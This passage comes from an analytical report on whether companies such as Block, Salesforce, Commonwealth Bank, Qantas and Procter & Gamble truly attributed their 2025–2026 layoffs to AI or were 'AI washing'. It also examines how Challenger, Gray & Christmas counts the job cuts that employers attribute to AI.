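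In the note reproduced in Fox 5 New York's *Block layoffs*, he also told staff that Block was not in trouble, and the company's accounts support this. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of earning it, rose 17% in 2025 to $10.36 billion, and growth sped up to 24% in the final quarter. So Block was not losing customers to AI, as Chegg was, or laying people off because sales had fallen.

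The best evidence that AI was doing some of the work came from Amrita Ahuja, who is both finance chief and chief operating officer. In the prepared remarks for the earnings call, which Block published, she said that the amount of production code shipped per engineer had risen by more than 40% since September. If Block wanted the same amount of code as before, a 40% rise would let it manage with this share of its engineers:

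1 ÷ 1.4 = 0.71

That would justify cutting 29% of the engineers, which is substantial but less than Block cut. Block also expected to grow by 18% in 2026, so it presumably wanted more code than before. The figure covers only engineers. Ahuja said that some of Block's automation projects were almost fully in use and others were at an earlier stage, but she did not say how many customer service or compliance jobs either group could do. The amount of code is also an imperfect measure of work, because AI makes it easy to write more code than a problem needs.

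The size and timing of the cut also support Dorsey's case. Block's earlier rounds had each removed about 1,000 people. It then cut more than 4,000 at once, three months after an investor day where it set out its long-term financial targets, so something probably changed over the winter. According to VectorShift's machine-written summary of the call, Dorsey said that AI models had become far more capable in December and that the reorganisation by function had given him confidence that the company could act as one. The summary may contain errors, but the December date matches the one that Altman and Andreessen give.

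Ahuja told Fortune (2026) in March that leadership had not set a percentage to cut. Managers had drawn up proposals that protected platform reliability, legal compliance, and plans for growth. Dorsey gave a similar account on a podcast, according to Fortune (2026). Leadership asked how few people could keep the service running, then how many it needed to satisfy regulators, and finally how many it needed to keep its promises to investors and rebuild the company around AI. They arrived at a reduction of about 40%. Only the last question involved AI, and any company asking the first two for the first time would probably find some people it could do without.

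Much of Dorsey's argument was about the future. He wrote that AI tools were improving faster every week, and that he would rather make the change on his own terms than "be forced into it reactively". He was openly giving the reasoning behind an anticipatory layoff. To the extent that this reasoning drove the decision, the cut was AI washing only under the loose definition.

### Overhiring, and what Dorsey said about it

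People on X immediately pointed to Block's hiring during the pandemic. Dorsey answered that Block had overhired because he had wrongly built separate company structures for Square and Cash App, "which we corrected mid 2024". Fox Business' *Jack Dorsey cuts nearly half of Block workforce amid major AI overhaul* quotes his whole reply, including his complaint that critics were ignoring the complexity Block had taken on through lending and banking.

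Malik (2026), a technology writer and investor, thought the reply discredited the AI explanation. In his view, Dorsey had admitted to a structural mistake and called fixing it an AI transformation. The Decoder was more cautious and judged that Dorsey was "at least partially" AI washing. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) linked the case to wider cynicism about companies that present ordinary cost-cutting as progress.

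Malik leaves out the second half of the reply. If Block had corrected its overhiring by mid-2024, that mistake can't explain layoffs in 2026. But the correction Block made in 2024 was to its structure. Merging two sets of engineers, designers and salespeople creates duplicate roles, which remain until somebody leaves. Block removed some duplication that year, but Fortune's source on the July reorganisation said that Dorsey had not hinted at any further layoffs, and the company still had more than 10,000 people 19 months later. Some of those who left in February 2026 may have been surplus since the merger. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) likewise traces the restructuring to 2024 and notes that the share price had lagged.

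Dorsey also gave a target, in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported. He wanted more than $2 million of gross profit per employee, against about $500,000 from 2019 to 2024. In 2025 Block made $10.36 billion with a little over 10,000 people, so the figure had already reached about $1 million before the big cut. With the gross profit that Block forecast for 2026 and its planned size, it becomes:

$12.2 billion ÷ 6,000 = $2.03 million

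With 10,000 people it would have been $1.22 million. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having fewer employees, and Block would reach the target whether AI had replaced the 4,000 people it cut or they had never had enough to do. The target shows how small Dorsey wanted the company to be, but not why he thought that size was possible.

### Block after the layoffs

If Block had cut too many jobs, it should have needed to rehire people, as Forrester expects many companies to do. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reports that the company had rehired about four people by 19 March, one of whom learned that the layoff had been a clerical error. Those four were about one in a thousand of the people laid off. Three weeks was too short a time for Block to find out whom it needed back, but it had not begun rehiring on a large scale.

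In August, Dorsey said AI was helping Block develop and ship products faster despite the loss of nearly half its staff, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In the third quarter, Block's gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.24 billion, and the company raised its forecast for the year. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, credit Cash App and steady consumer spending for the results. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes a 92% rise in adjusted operating income, to $923 million, almost entirely to Cash App's lending.

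That attribution understates the layoffs' effect. Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. Adjusted operating income rose by $443 million from $480 million in the same quarter of 2025. If the savings arrive evenly over the year, they account for roughly half of that increase. The restructuring had cost $495 million by the end of September, which the savings would cover in about seven months. Block therefore had a strong financial reason to make the cuts, whatever it thought of AI.

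商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, points out that Block's spending on product development fell by 11% while gross profit grew, and concludes that AI was filling the gap left by the departed staff. The figures don't establish that, because a company that laid off people it didn't need would also spend less and keep growing. Block's gross profit had been rising at a similar rate just before the cut. It is also unclear why spending on product development fell by only 11% when the workforce shrank by over 40%. Block may have spared its developers, paid the remaining ones more, or spent part of the savings on AI. There is a little evidence against the last explanation, since Fortune (2026) reported that people in AI-focused roles were among those laid off, which would be odd if the main purpose had been to pay for AI.

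According to the same Taiwanese report, Block has begun selling its internal AI tools to other companies through a platform called Builderlab. Dorsey's later statements about how well Block runs with half the people therefore also advertise those tools, much as layoffs that an OpenAI customer attributes to AI advertise OpenAI's products.

On 4 November, the day after the results, Block began another round of layoffs. Its size is not public. Baller Alert, citing Business Insider, describes an internal notice covering customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. The notice mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not name AI. In February, Dorsey had justified a single large cut by saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dorsey’s Block to Cut Over 4,000 Jobs, Citing AI Driven Shift*.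 The November round suggests either that he had misjudged how many people Block needed or that its tools had since improved enough to replace more of them.

If the better tools were AI, the November cut may be a clearer case of displacement than the February one, because Block linked it to tools that now handled the routine work involved. Yet it would not count as an AI-attributed layoff. Employers can wrongly blame AI for layoffs, but they can also leave it out when it is the cause, so a list of announcements that mention AI would miss such cuts.

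In early December, Dorsey was still explaining the February layoffs. He said that the chain of command had been slowing down information and that he wanted a model with fewer bosses, according to Qué!'s Spanish article *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026). This sounds much like what Galetti said about Amazon's layers. Dorsey's original note to staff had already paired AI with "smaller and flatter teams", so he was not retracting it, but he had wanted flatter teams since at least 2024.

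Block's layoffs thus include at least three of the five kinds. AI had taken over some engineering work, and Dorsey cut jobs in advance because he expected it to take over much more. Block would have cut some of the jobs anyway, because they dated from the years of overhiring or because Dorsey preferred a smaller company. Only the loss of customers to AI is clearly absent, though little suggests that Block made the cuts mainly to pay for AI.

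### Why the executives' own words count for more

Malik and The Decoder worked from headcounts and old shareholder letters, which show that Block had other reasons to cut jobs, but not whether those reasons were enough to explain the cuts. These records would have made an outsider suspicious regardless of whether AI had caused a tenth of the layoffs or nine tenths. Jassy and Dorsey saw the staffing plans and took part in the decisions.

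Jassy had a commercial reason to credit AI with replacing the 14,000 employees, because Amazon sells AI tools to other companies through its cloud business. Instead, he told investors that AI had not replaced them. His denial is strong evidence that AI had displaced few of those people, but it is not conclusive, because he also had reasons to play AI down. Layoffs blamed on AI are unpopular, and he was asking his remaining staff to embrace the technology. His denial also doesn't rule out that Amazon made the layoffs in anticipation of AI.

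Dorsey's admission that Block overhired is almost certainly true, because he gained nothing by telling the public that he had built the company wrongly. His claim that he fixed the problem in 2024 needs support from other evidence, because it protected the AI explanation, which investors had just rewarded with a jump in the share price. The warnings to up to 10% of the staff earlier in February count against that claim.

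Neither man gave a number, and "not really" can't be turned into one. At Amazon it could mean that AI accounted for none of the layoffs or for a small part of them. For Block it is possible to try some estimates, and they come out far apart. Suppose first that without AI Block would have made only the cuts it was already considering in its annual reviews. Those were at most 10% of fewer than 11,000 people, so the washed share of the announcement would be no more than about:

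1,100 ÷ 4,000 = 27.5%

Even this could be too high, since companies often replace people they fire for poor performance, and some of the employees who were warned may have left before Dorsey counted his 4,000.

Suppose instead that Block would have kept shrinking at its earlier pace. It went from 13,000 people in late 2023 to a little over 10,000 in February 2026, a loss of about 1,300 a year. After one more year, a third of the 4,000 jobs would have disappeared even without AI. After three years all of them would have, and AI would only have brought the layoffs forward. Andreessen would say that Block could have made the whole cut at once without AI, in which case the share of layoffs wrongly blamed on AI is 100% from the start.

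All of these estimates use the same public figures. They differ because each is based on a different assumption about what Dorsey would have decided without AI, a decision he never had to make. His three questions about the minimum number of staff come closest to a plan that could settle the question. If Block had also worked out how many people it needed without the new tools, the difference between the two numbers would be the effect of AI on its layoffs, but neither Dorsey nor Ahuja has mentioned such a calculation.

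## Other companies that cited AI: replacement, offshoring and reversals

Claims that AI has replaced workers are easier to check in customer service than in engineering work like Block's, because a company can count the questions it receives, how many a machine resolves, and how many people handle the rest. In July 2025, the same month Altman said AI had eliminated customer support as a job, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a "voice bot" had made 45 of its phone staff unnecessary. It withdrew the claim within weeks. By early September, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was saying he needed 4,000 fewer people in support. Salesforce still says AI is doing the work, but denies that it laid off 4,000 people.

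### Salesforce's 4,000 support jobs

Benioff said on a podcast that he had cut Salesforce's support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000" (Burleigh, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says his company has cut 4,000 customer service*). He credited Agentforce, the AI agents that Salesforce sells and also uses on its own help site. According to the fuller quotation in ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*, the agents and human staff had each held about 1.5 million conversations with customers over the same period, and customers were about equally satisfied with both. Only months earlier, Benioff had told Fortune that he kept asking other chief executives what AI they were using for their big layoffs, because he wasn't sure that AI replaced people.

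Many readers took the 4,000 to be layoffs, and The Daily Upside reported them that way, but Benioff had said "reduced". A Salesforce spokesperson told Fortune that AI had lowered the number of support cases, so the company no longer needed to fill vacancies for support engineers, and that it had moved hundreds of people into other teams. According to *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI* (Bacudo, 2026), the company denied in February 2026 that it had laid off 4,000 employees or replaced 4,000 roles with AI. The second denial is hard to reconcile with Benioff's statement that he needed "less heads" because of AI.

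If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, at least 3,000 of the original 9,000 must have left the support team in some other way. Losing a third of the team in about a year is a lot, though many people leave customer service jobs every year. AI could have displaced thousands of workers without Salesforce laying off many, because the people who lost out would mostly be applicants it never hired, and layoff counts don't include them.

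The company's own figures suggest that AI took over less of the human work than "half of all conversations" implies. In its results for the quarter to April 2025, Salesforce reported that Agentforce had handled more than 750,000 requests and reduced the number of support cases by 7% from a year earlier. If the need for staff falls in line with cases, that would justify losing:

9,000 × 7% = 630 jobs

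Many of the agents' conversations were probably with customers who would otherwise have searched the help pages or given up. The comparison is rough, because the figure is some months older than Benioff's remarks and the number of cases might have grown without AI. But Benioff also said support costs had fallen by only 17%, while the staff had shrunk by 44%. Part of that gap may come from the cost of running the AI and from salaries Salesforce had paid before people left.

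Later figures are more favourable. Salesforce says on an undated page about its workforce that Agentforce held 2.6 million conversations in its first year on the help site. It says Agentforce now resolves 63% of customers' questions, with satisfaction scores roughly equal to those of human staff. Meanwhile, the company was adding thousands of jobs in sales and professional services. Those are different kinds of work, so the hiring doesn't contradict the claim that it needs fewer people in support.

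All of these numbers come from Salesforce, which wants other employers to buy the same product. The Information's *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* questions how well it works, and Bacudo describes a home security company whose AI agents sometimes failed to send customers a survey until a fixed rule took over that step. Salesforce replied that such rules are standard design and that its confidence in the technology had grown. A missed survey at one customer is weak evidence about Salesforce's own help desk. AI probably displaced many support workers there, though perhaps far fewer than 4,000.

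That conclusion doesn't apply to the company's other layoffs. In August 2026 Salesforce announced its third round of the year, cutting 133 of its roughly 80,000 jobs (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*). Most of the listed roles were in engineering. Benioff had credited AI over the past year with making the company more efficient, but Salesforce did not say whether AI played a role in these cuts, and its filings with state authorities did not mention it.

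### Two reversals: Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

Commonwealth Bank made an unusually specific claim. It told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because the voice bot now handled incoming customer calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls to its staff by about 2,000 a week, a figure that appears in People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. Divided among the people who were to go, that is:

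2,000 ÷ 45 = 44 calls a week

This is about nine calls per working day for each job cut, and people who answer phones full time usually take many more. If each of them took 30 a day, 2,000 fewer calls a week would free about 13 people. So even if the bank's figure was right, the bot could have replaced all 45 workers only if the calls were very long.

The union did not accept the figure. Its members reported that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says the bank refused to be open about call numbers, so the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts, telling Human Resources Director (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*) that it had not considered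 "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the staff choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other ones and leaving.

The bank admitted a mistake about staffing, but it did not say that the bot had failed or that it had used the bot as an excuse. If the bank honestly overestimated the bot, that would not be AI washing under the strict definition. But it could have issued the same apology if it had wanted a cheaper call centre and had not expected anyone to check the numbers.

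The job cuts continued after the reversal. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) lists about 300 early in 2026, 176 technology and engineering roles in July, and another 172 technology roles in September. The union puts the year's total at more than 1,000, while the bank says that over 500 of those affected moved to other jobs at the bank. In July the union accused the bank of advertising similar roles in India, which the bank denied, as iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* also reports. In September the bank explained that "customer needs, technology and how we work continue to evolve", which nobody can check against the number of phone calls.

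The other well-known reversal is at Klarna, a Swedish payments company. Burleigh writes that its AI agents do the work of 700 customer service employees. Salesforce says that Klarna replaced 700 employees with AI and was hiring humans again less than a year later. The claims differ because a company can estimate that its chatbot does the work of 700 people without having dismissed 700 people. The return to hiring shows that Klarna still wanted humans for some of the work, but not how many. If it hired 50, AI could still be doing the work of the other 650. Salesforce also had a reason to tell the story this way, since it contrasted Klarna with its own policy of "reshaping, not reducing" its workforce.

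### Qantas and the Australian dispute

The Australian airline Qantas announced on 10 November 2026 that an outsourcing deal with the consulting firm Accenture would affect about 850 corporate jobs. Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026) puts that at about 3% of Qantas's 28,000 staff in Australia. Accenture's teams in India will take over most of the work first, and automation and AI will change it further "over time". Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026) reports that the first changes are due by mid-2027 and cover finance, procurement, personnel and marketing.

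Qantas chief executive Vanessa Hudson cited AI as a reason for urgency, saying that leading organisations were transforming themselves with it and that "standing still is not an option". In the reported statements, the airline did not claim that AI could already do these jobs. The Australian Services Union, which represents the affected staff, accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs" and said the airline had told it earlier in the year that it had no plan to move jobs overseas. *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026) reports that Qantas said it would keep consulting the unions and try to find people other roles, but did not respond to the charge of AI washing.

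Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, asked in the same article why Qantas first has to give the work to another group of employees if AI is making the jobs redundant. Accenture may need to make the work more uniform before it can automate it, and the savings Qantas expects from AI may have helped make the deal attractive. In that case, Qantas would be making some of the 850 cuts in anticipation of automation.

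But lower wages in India are reason enough to move finance and personnel work there, and companies were doing so long before ChatGPT. Qantas also had reasons to save money. Its annual profit had fallen by 19.7%, and four days before the announcement it had said it would keep adjusting fares and flights because of higher fuel costs. It would probably have moved much of this work without AI. To the extent that Qantas presented the move as a response to AI, it is the most convincing example of AI washing in this group. It is still a mild example, because the airline announced the move to India in the same statement.

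Jose and Chen write that other companies across Australia have cut staff at home while expanding in India, the Philippines and Vietnam, without explicitly mentioning AI in their announcements. In some cases, AI's role is less clear. Telstra, the telecoms company, cut jobs at an AI joint venture with Accenture and moved some of the work to India. National Australia Bank is cutting 2,500 staff, and the phrase quoted in the headline of Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026) could refer to AI, ordinary software or both.

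The unions generally argue that cheaper workers abroad, not AI, are replacing Australians. This fits Qantas well but not Commonwealth Bank's 45 phone jobs, where the union's own evidence was that the work had stayed in Australia and the remaining staff were struggling to keep up with it.

### Procter & Gamble, Snap and Atlassian

Procter & Gamble, the US maker of household goods, will cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030 as it automates more of the work, its head of product supply, Luc Reynaert, told investors on 19 November 2026. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) adds that the cut includes contractors. The company had earlier said that it had 52,000 employees in these areas, manufacturing and logistics, in 35 countries, according to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). Based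 on that number, the company would cut 10,400 to 15,600 jobs.

P&G's sales were growing, so it is not cutting jobs because it lost customers. It expects the savings to reach $1.8 billion a year by the end of the decade. *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* (Sellers, 2026) and trend.at give a target of $10 billion, presumably a total over several years.

Reynaert spoke of automation, which includes conveyor belts and packing robots that need no AI. The plan also continues Supply 3.0, a programme the company has used for several years to try to improve its supply chain. So the company would probably have cut some of these jobs even without recent advances in AI. It has not blamed AI for the cuts, so anyone who counts the 15,000 jobs as AI layoffs is making that attribution themselves.

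The plan may not require many layoffs either. To shrink by 20% over four years, a workforce has to lose about 5.4% of its people each year:

0.946 × 0.946 × 0.946 × 0.946 = 0.80

A 30% cut would require about 8.5% of workers to leave each year. If that many retire or resign, Procter & Gamble could reach its target by not replacing them, much as Salesforce says it did. Outsiders won't know how much of the work the machines have taken over until the plants have run for some time with fewer people.

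The technology companies that cited AI in 2026 acted faster. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April, or 16% of its staff. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that Atlassian, an Australian maker of project management software, cut 1,600 jobs and named AI as a factor. WiseTech, which makes logistics software, also blamed AI for its cuts. Andreessen's objection about the quality of AI doesn't apply to these three companies because they acted too late.

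That makes displacement possible, but a software company that mentions AI may also mean that it has lost customers to AI or wants to spend the savings on AI research. Jose and Chen report that Atlassian and WiseTech attributed their cuts to AI, but they don't name any task that AI had taken over or any system that was doing it, and neither company answered their request for comment. The attribution is therefore very weak evidence that AI replaced workers.

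### Signs of a credible attribution

When a company blames AI for job cuts, an outsider can check whether it says which tasks AI is taking over, whether it already uses a system that does them, whether the same amount of work still gets done, and whether other people now do the work.

| Case | Named tasks | System in use | Work still gets done | No other people doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce support | Yes, answering customers' questions | Yes | Yes, by its own figures | Apparently |
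| Commonwealth Bank's 45 roles | Yes, answering calls | Yes | Only with overtime | No, team leaders took calls |
| Qantas | Only departments | Not yet, for most of the work | Too early to know | No, Accenture's staff |
| Procter & Gamble | Only broad areas | In part | Too early to know | Too early to know |

A company can easily name a task and a system and still be wrong, as Commonwealth Bank was. But these details make a claim checkable, because the bank's staff could compare its statement about phone calls with the calls they were taking. Forrester asks whether a company has a mature AI system, which covers only the second column, so the bank might have passed its test.

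The last two columns are harder to fake, since customers notice long queues and colleagues notice who is working overtime. Even so, steady output may only mean that the company had surplus staff, as at Block. It helps if the company can show how much work the AI is doing, as Salesforce did with its count of conversations. The search for replacements also has to include contractors and suppliers, or it would find none for the 850 people at Qantas.

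These signs are better at detecting displacement than AI washing. Suppose Salesforce had employed 1,000 more support staff than it needed in 2024. It would have cut those jobs even without AI, though AI could be answering half the questions. A layoff that shows none of the signs isn't proof of a pretext either, since a company that sincerely expected AI to take over the work later might show none of them.

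### Which cases reach the press

Reporters do not choose these cases at random. A chatbot that quietly takes over some work while a company stops hiring is hardly news, but a bank that apologises to 45 people is. American Banker, a US trade paper, covered those 45 jobs on the other side of the world, although the bank went on to cut over 20 times as many in 2026. The effect on a reader's impression can be large. Suppose 100 companies replace staff with AI and ten of them later reverse the decision. If the press reports eight of the ten reversals but only nine of the 90 other cases, the reversals make up:

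8 ÷ 17 = 47%

The true share is 10%. Someone who followed the news closely would think that AI replacements fail about half the time.

Reversals may be more common than reporters can discover, even though they report most of the ones they find. Companies that sell AI advertise their successes, which is why so much is known about Salesforce's help desk. Commonwealth Bank's mistake came to light because its staff had a union that could take the dispute to a tribunal, and a similar mistake at a company without a union might never become public.

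One good case each of AI washing and displacement is enough to support Altman's claim that some of each occurs, no matter how reporters found it. Qantas and Salesforce come reasonably close to being such cases. We still couldn't work out the percentage he said he didn't know by adding more famous cases, because nobody knows how many ordinary ones the press has left out.

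## Counting the reasons employers give for job cuts

The monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas is the nearest thing to a full list of layoff announcements. Many articles cite its figure of 55,000 AI-attributed layoffs in 2025 alongside Altman's remarks. The figure for January to November 2026 was 142,393. The rise could mean that AI is displacing many more workers, or that more employers are using it as an excuse. The firm's counting method makes it hard to tell which.

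### How the firm compiles the count

Researchers at Challenger, Gray & Christmas gather layoff plans from public statements and government filings, according to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives. They sort the cuts by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. Each cut gets one reason, and the 28 categories in the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) add up to 1,206,374, the total number of cuts announced in 2025. AI has had its own category since 2023.

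Layoffs often have several causes, as Block's did. If the firm put Block under AI, it added all of the roughly 4,000 jobs to the AI total, including those Block would have cut anyway. Some other categories, such as "restructuring" and "closing", describe what a company did rather than why, and the reason may have been AI.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) explains how the firm classified two unclear cases. Visa, the card network, said it was shrinking by 7% to become more efficient, and that AI would change how the work was done. The firm attributed those cuts to AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, cut 12 nursing jobs in utilization review, which checks whether treatment is necessary, after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing the nurses, which hospital leaders called misleading. Because the hospital had not made clear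 what the software was, the firm filed the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

The AI total included Visa's cuts, though Visa was talking about what AI would do in the future, but not Montefiore's, though AI may already have been doing the nurses' work there. Counting cuts by the employer's stated reason is reasonable for a firm that can't inspect anyone's software, but it means the category records only what employers say.

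The firm also counts planned cuts rather than actual departures. When a company announces cuts over several years, the firm counts them all in the month of the announcement. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges and publishes notes on economic data, warns that the count doesn't separate layoffs from attrition, where a company doesn't replace people who leave. The count also misses jobs that employers cut in small batches. CME Group (2026) adds that some of the announced cuts may be unfilled vacancies and others may never happen.

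Even so, the totals contain some information about real layoffs. Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026) compared them with the US government's quarterly layoff figures, excluding the pandemic. It used a Granger test, which checks whether past announcements help to predict layoffs better than past layoffs alone. They did, at the 1% significance level. The test covered all announcements together, so it doesn't show that the reasons employers gave are accurate. A single month's total is also a poor guide to the year. January 2026 had the most announced cuts of any January since 2009, but the total for the first 11 months was 41% lower than in 2025.

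### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Employers attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025, compared with 16,989 in the previous two years combined. October alone accounted for 31,039 (Paoli, 2025), more than half the year's total, while December had 142.

The table continues the series through 2026. The spring figures come from Search Engine Journal's *AI Leads All Reasons For U.S. Job Cuts In March, Report Says* (2026), CME Group's note on April and eWeek's *AI Is Now the Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026). August and September share a row because their combined AI figure is the annual total minus the other months.

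| Month of 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | About 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | About 4,700 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
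| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI was the leading reason given for job cuts every month from March to July, then almost disappeared from the announcements until November. The technology's usefulness can't have fallen and recovered that quickly. A few large employers can change the monthly totals substantially, and Block's announcement alone would account for most of February's AI cuts.

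The AI total can depend heavily on how the firm counting the cuts classifies those of a single company, such as Amazon. Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January were more than twice that month's AI total, so the firm must have put most or all of them under another reason. That fits with Amazon not mentioning AI that month. It is harder to tell how the firm classified Amazon's 14,000 cuts of October 2025, because its tables don't name companies. If it counted them under AI, they made up a quarter of the AI total for 2025, even though Andy Jassy said two days after the announcement that AI had not really driven them.

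### Why the AI figure rose

Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI by the end of November, 160% more than the 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2025). Total announced cuts fell by 41% between the same two periods, from 1,170,821 to 692,510.

Much of that fall was in government job cuts. In 2025 the firm attributed 293,753 cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, and 2026 had nothing comparable. Outside government, announced cuts fell by only 22%. AI's share of these cuts rose from 6% to 21%, so the end of the DOGE cuts explains little of the increase.

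Employers' growing willingness to cite AI explains more. In the first half of 2025, CFO Dive reported, employers explicitly attributed only 75 cuts to AI, while about 20,000 were listed under "technological update". Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected that some of those were AI cuts by companies that "don't want press on it". In the second half of the year, the AI category grew by more than 54,000 and the firm almost stopped using the "possibly AI" label, which it applied to 20,219 cuts in 2025 and 12 in the first seven months of 2026.

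Adding the two categories together gives a fairer comparison. If the label stayed as rare after July, the change from the first 11 months of 2025 to the same months of 2026 is:

(142,393 + 12) ÷ (54,694 + 20,219) = 1.90

That is a rise of 90%, which is still large but far below 160%. The 90% figure may be too low, since some of the 20,219 cuts probably had nothing to do with AI.

The technology industry's figures also suggest a change in the reasons employers give. Technology companies announced 24,914 more cuts in January to November 2026 than a year earlier, but AI-attributed cuts in all industries rose by 87,699. Andy Challenger said in the July report that AI-related cutting had been limited outside technology. So a good part of the increase must come from technology companies citing AI in place of other reasons, rather than from additional layoffs.

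This would happen if companies had started blaming AI for layoffs they used to call restructuring. It would also happen if they had mostly finished correcting the overhiring of 2020 to 2022 by 2026 and AI had become a real cause of new cuts. Andy Challenger's explanation is that naming AI "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away". He said companies had swung from hedging to "aggressively citing it". That explains a change in wording, but a company with a motive for naming AI may still be telling the truth.

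### "Less than 1%" and 4.5%

Two articles on AI and layoffs gave different but correct shares for the same 55,000 layoffs of 2025, because they divided by different totals. Gizmodo's report on Altman's interview put them at "less than 1%" of all job losses that year. Nine days before he spoke, Fortune (2026) had put them at 4.5% of the cuts that companies announced.

Fortune's figure uses the firm's own count of announced cuts:

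54,836 ÷ 1,206,374 = 4.5%

Gizmodo's wording calls for a much larger number, all layoffs and discharges in the United States. The government estimates these in a monthly survey of employers known as JOLTS, which includes layoffs that never made the news. A typical recent month has had roughly 1.7 million, or 20.4 million a year:

54,836 ÷ 20,400,000 = 0.27%

The exact number hardly matters here, since any annual total above about 5.5 million puts the share below 1%.

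The two totals differ so much because most employers never announce a layoff. A restaurant that lets two waiters go, for example, doesn't issue a press release. The 1.2 million cuts announced in 2025 equal about 6% of the 20.4 million, but this comparison is approximate because some announced cuts never become layoffs.

The 4.5% better measures how often employers name AI when they announce cuts, and it would be 6% without the DOGE cuts. The 0.27% shows how small the AI-attributed cuts are beside the ordinary turnover of a large economy. Even the 142,393 AI-attributed cuts in 2026 come to about 0.8% of eleven typical months of layoffs. But treating the 0.27% as the share of layoffs that AI caused would assume that AI played no part in any unannounced layoff, and the firm has no record of why those employers let people go.

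Altman said he didn't know what percentage of the layoffs blamed on AI would have happened anyway. Neither figure measures that percentage, which would be a share of the 54,836 layoffs blamed on AI. Gizmodo offered the small share of job losses blamed on AI as a sign that he was "probably onto something", but that share would still be less than 1% if AI had really caused every one of those layoffs and there had been no AI washing.

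### False blame and silence

The count could miss the true effect of AI in either direction. Employers who falsely blame AI make it too high, and employers who keep quiet about AI make it too low. For announced cuts, the relationship is:

cuts caused by AI = cuts attributed to AI − washed cuts + cuts caused by AI but attributed to something else

Only the number of cuts that employers attributed to AI is public. If half of the 142,393 such cuts in 2026 would have happened anyway, and no employer hid AI's role in other cuts, AI would have caused about 71,000. If a tenth would have happened anyway, and AI also caused 100,000 cuts that employers attributed to other reasons, the total would be about 228,000, more than three times as many. The firm would have published the same figure in both cases.

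The second case requires many employers to have left AI out of their stated reasons, but the other categories are large enough to include those cuts. Through July 2026, employers attributed 57,476 cuts to restructuring and 34,702 to cost-cutting, and a company that had automated some of its work could give either reason. Block's November layoffs may be a later example.

Following the count over time doesn't solve the problem, because a rise may only mean that employers have become more open about AI. Andy Challenger expects companies to choose their words more carefully as governments begin to regulate, making AI's effect on jobs harder to track. The AI figure could then fall while displacement grew.

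The count sets a rough upper limit on AI washing because it includes the cuts employers blamed on AI, whether truthfully or not. At most about 21% of the cuts announced in the first 11 months of 2026, and at most about 4.5% of those in 2025, could have been falsely blamed on AI. The limit is rough because an announcement that mentions AI as a secondary reason may be counted in another category. The count sets no similar limit on displacement, which can happen without anyone mentioning AI.

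The AI category also mixes several of the five kinds of layoff. Visa's announcement looks like an anticipatory layoff. According to CME Group, Andy Challenger said in April that the money for eliminated roles was going to AI, which describes an AI-funding layoff. Neither kind shows that AI was doing the work. Even if every employer were honest, the 142,393 would not be a count of people AI had replaced.

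### The return of AI in November

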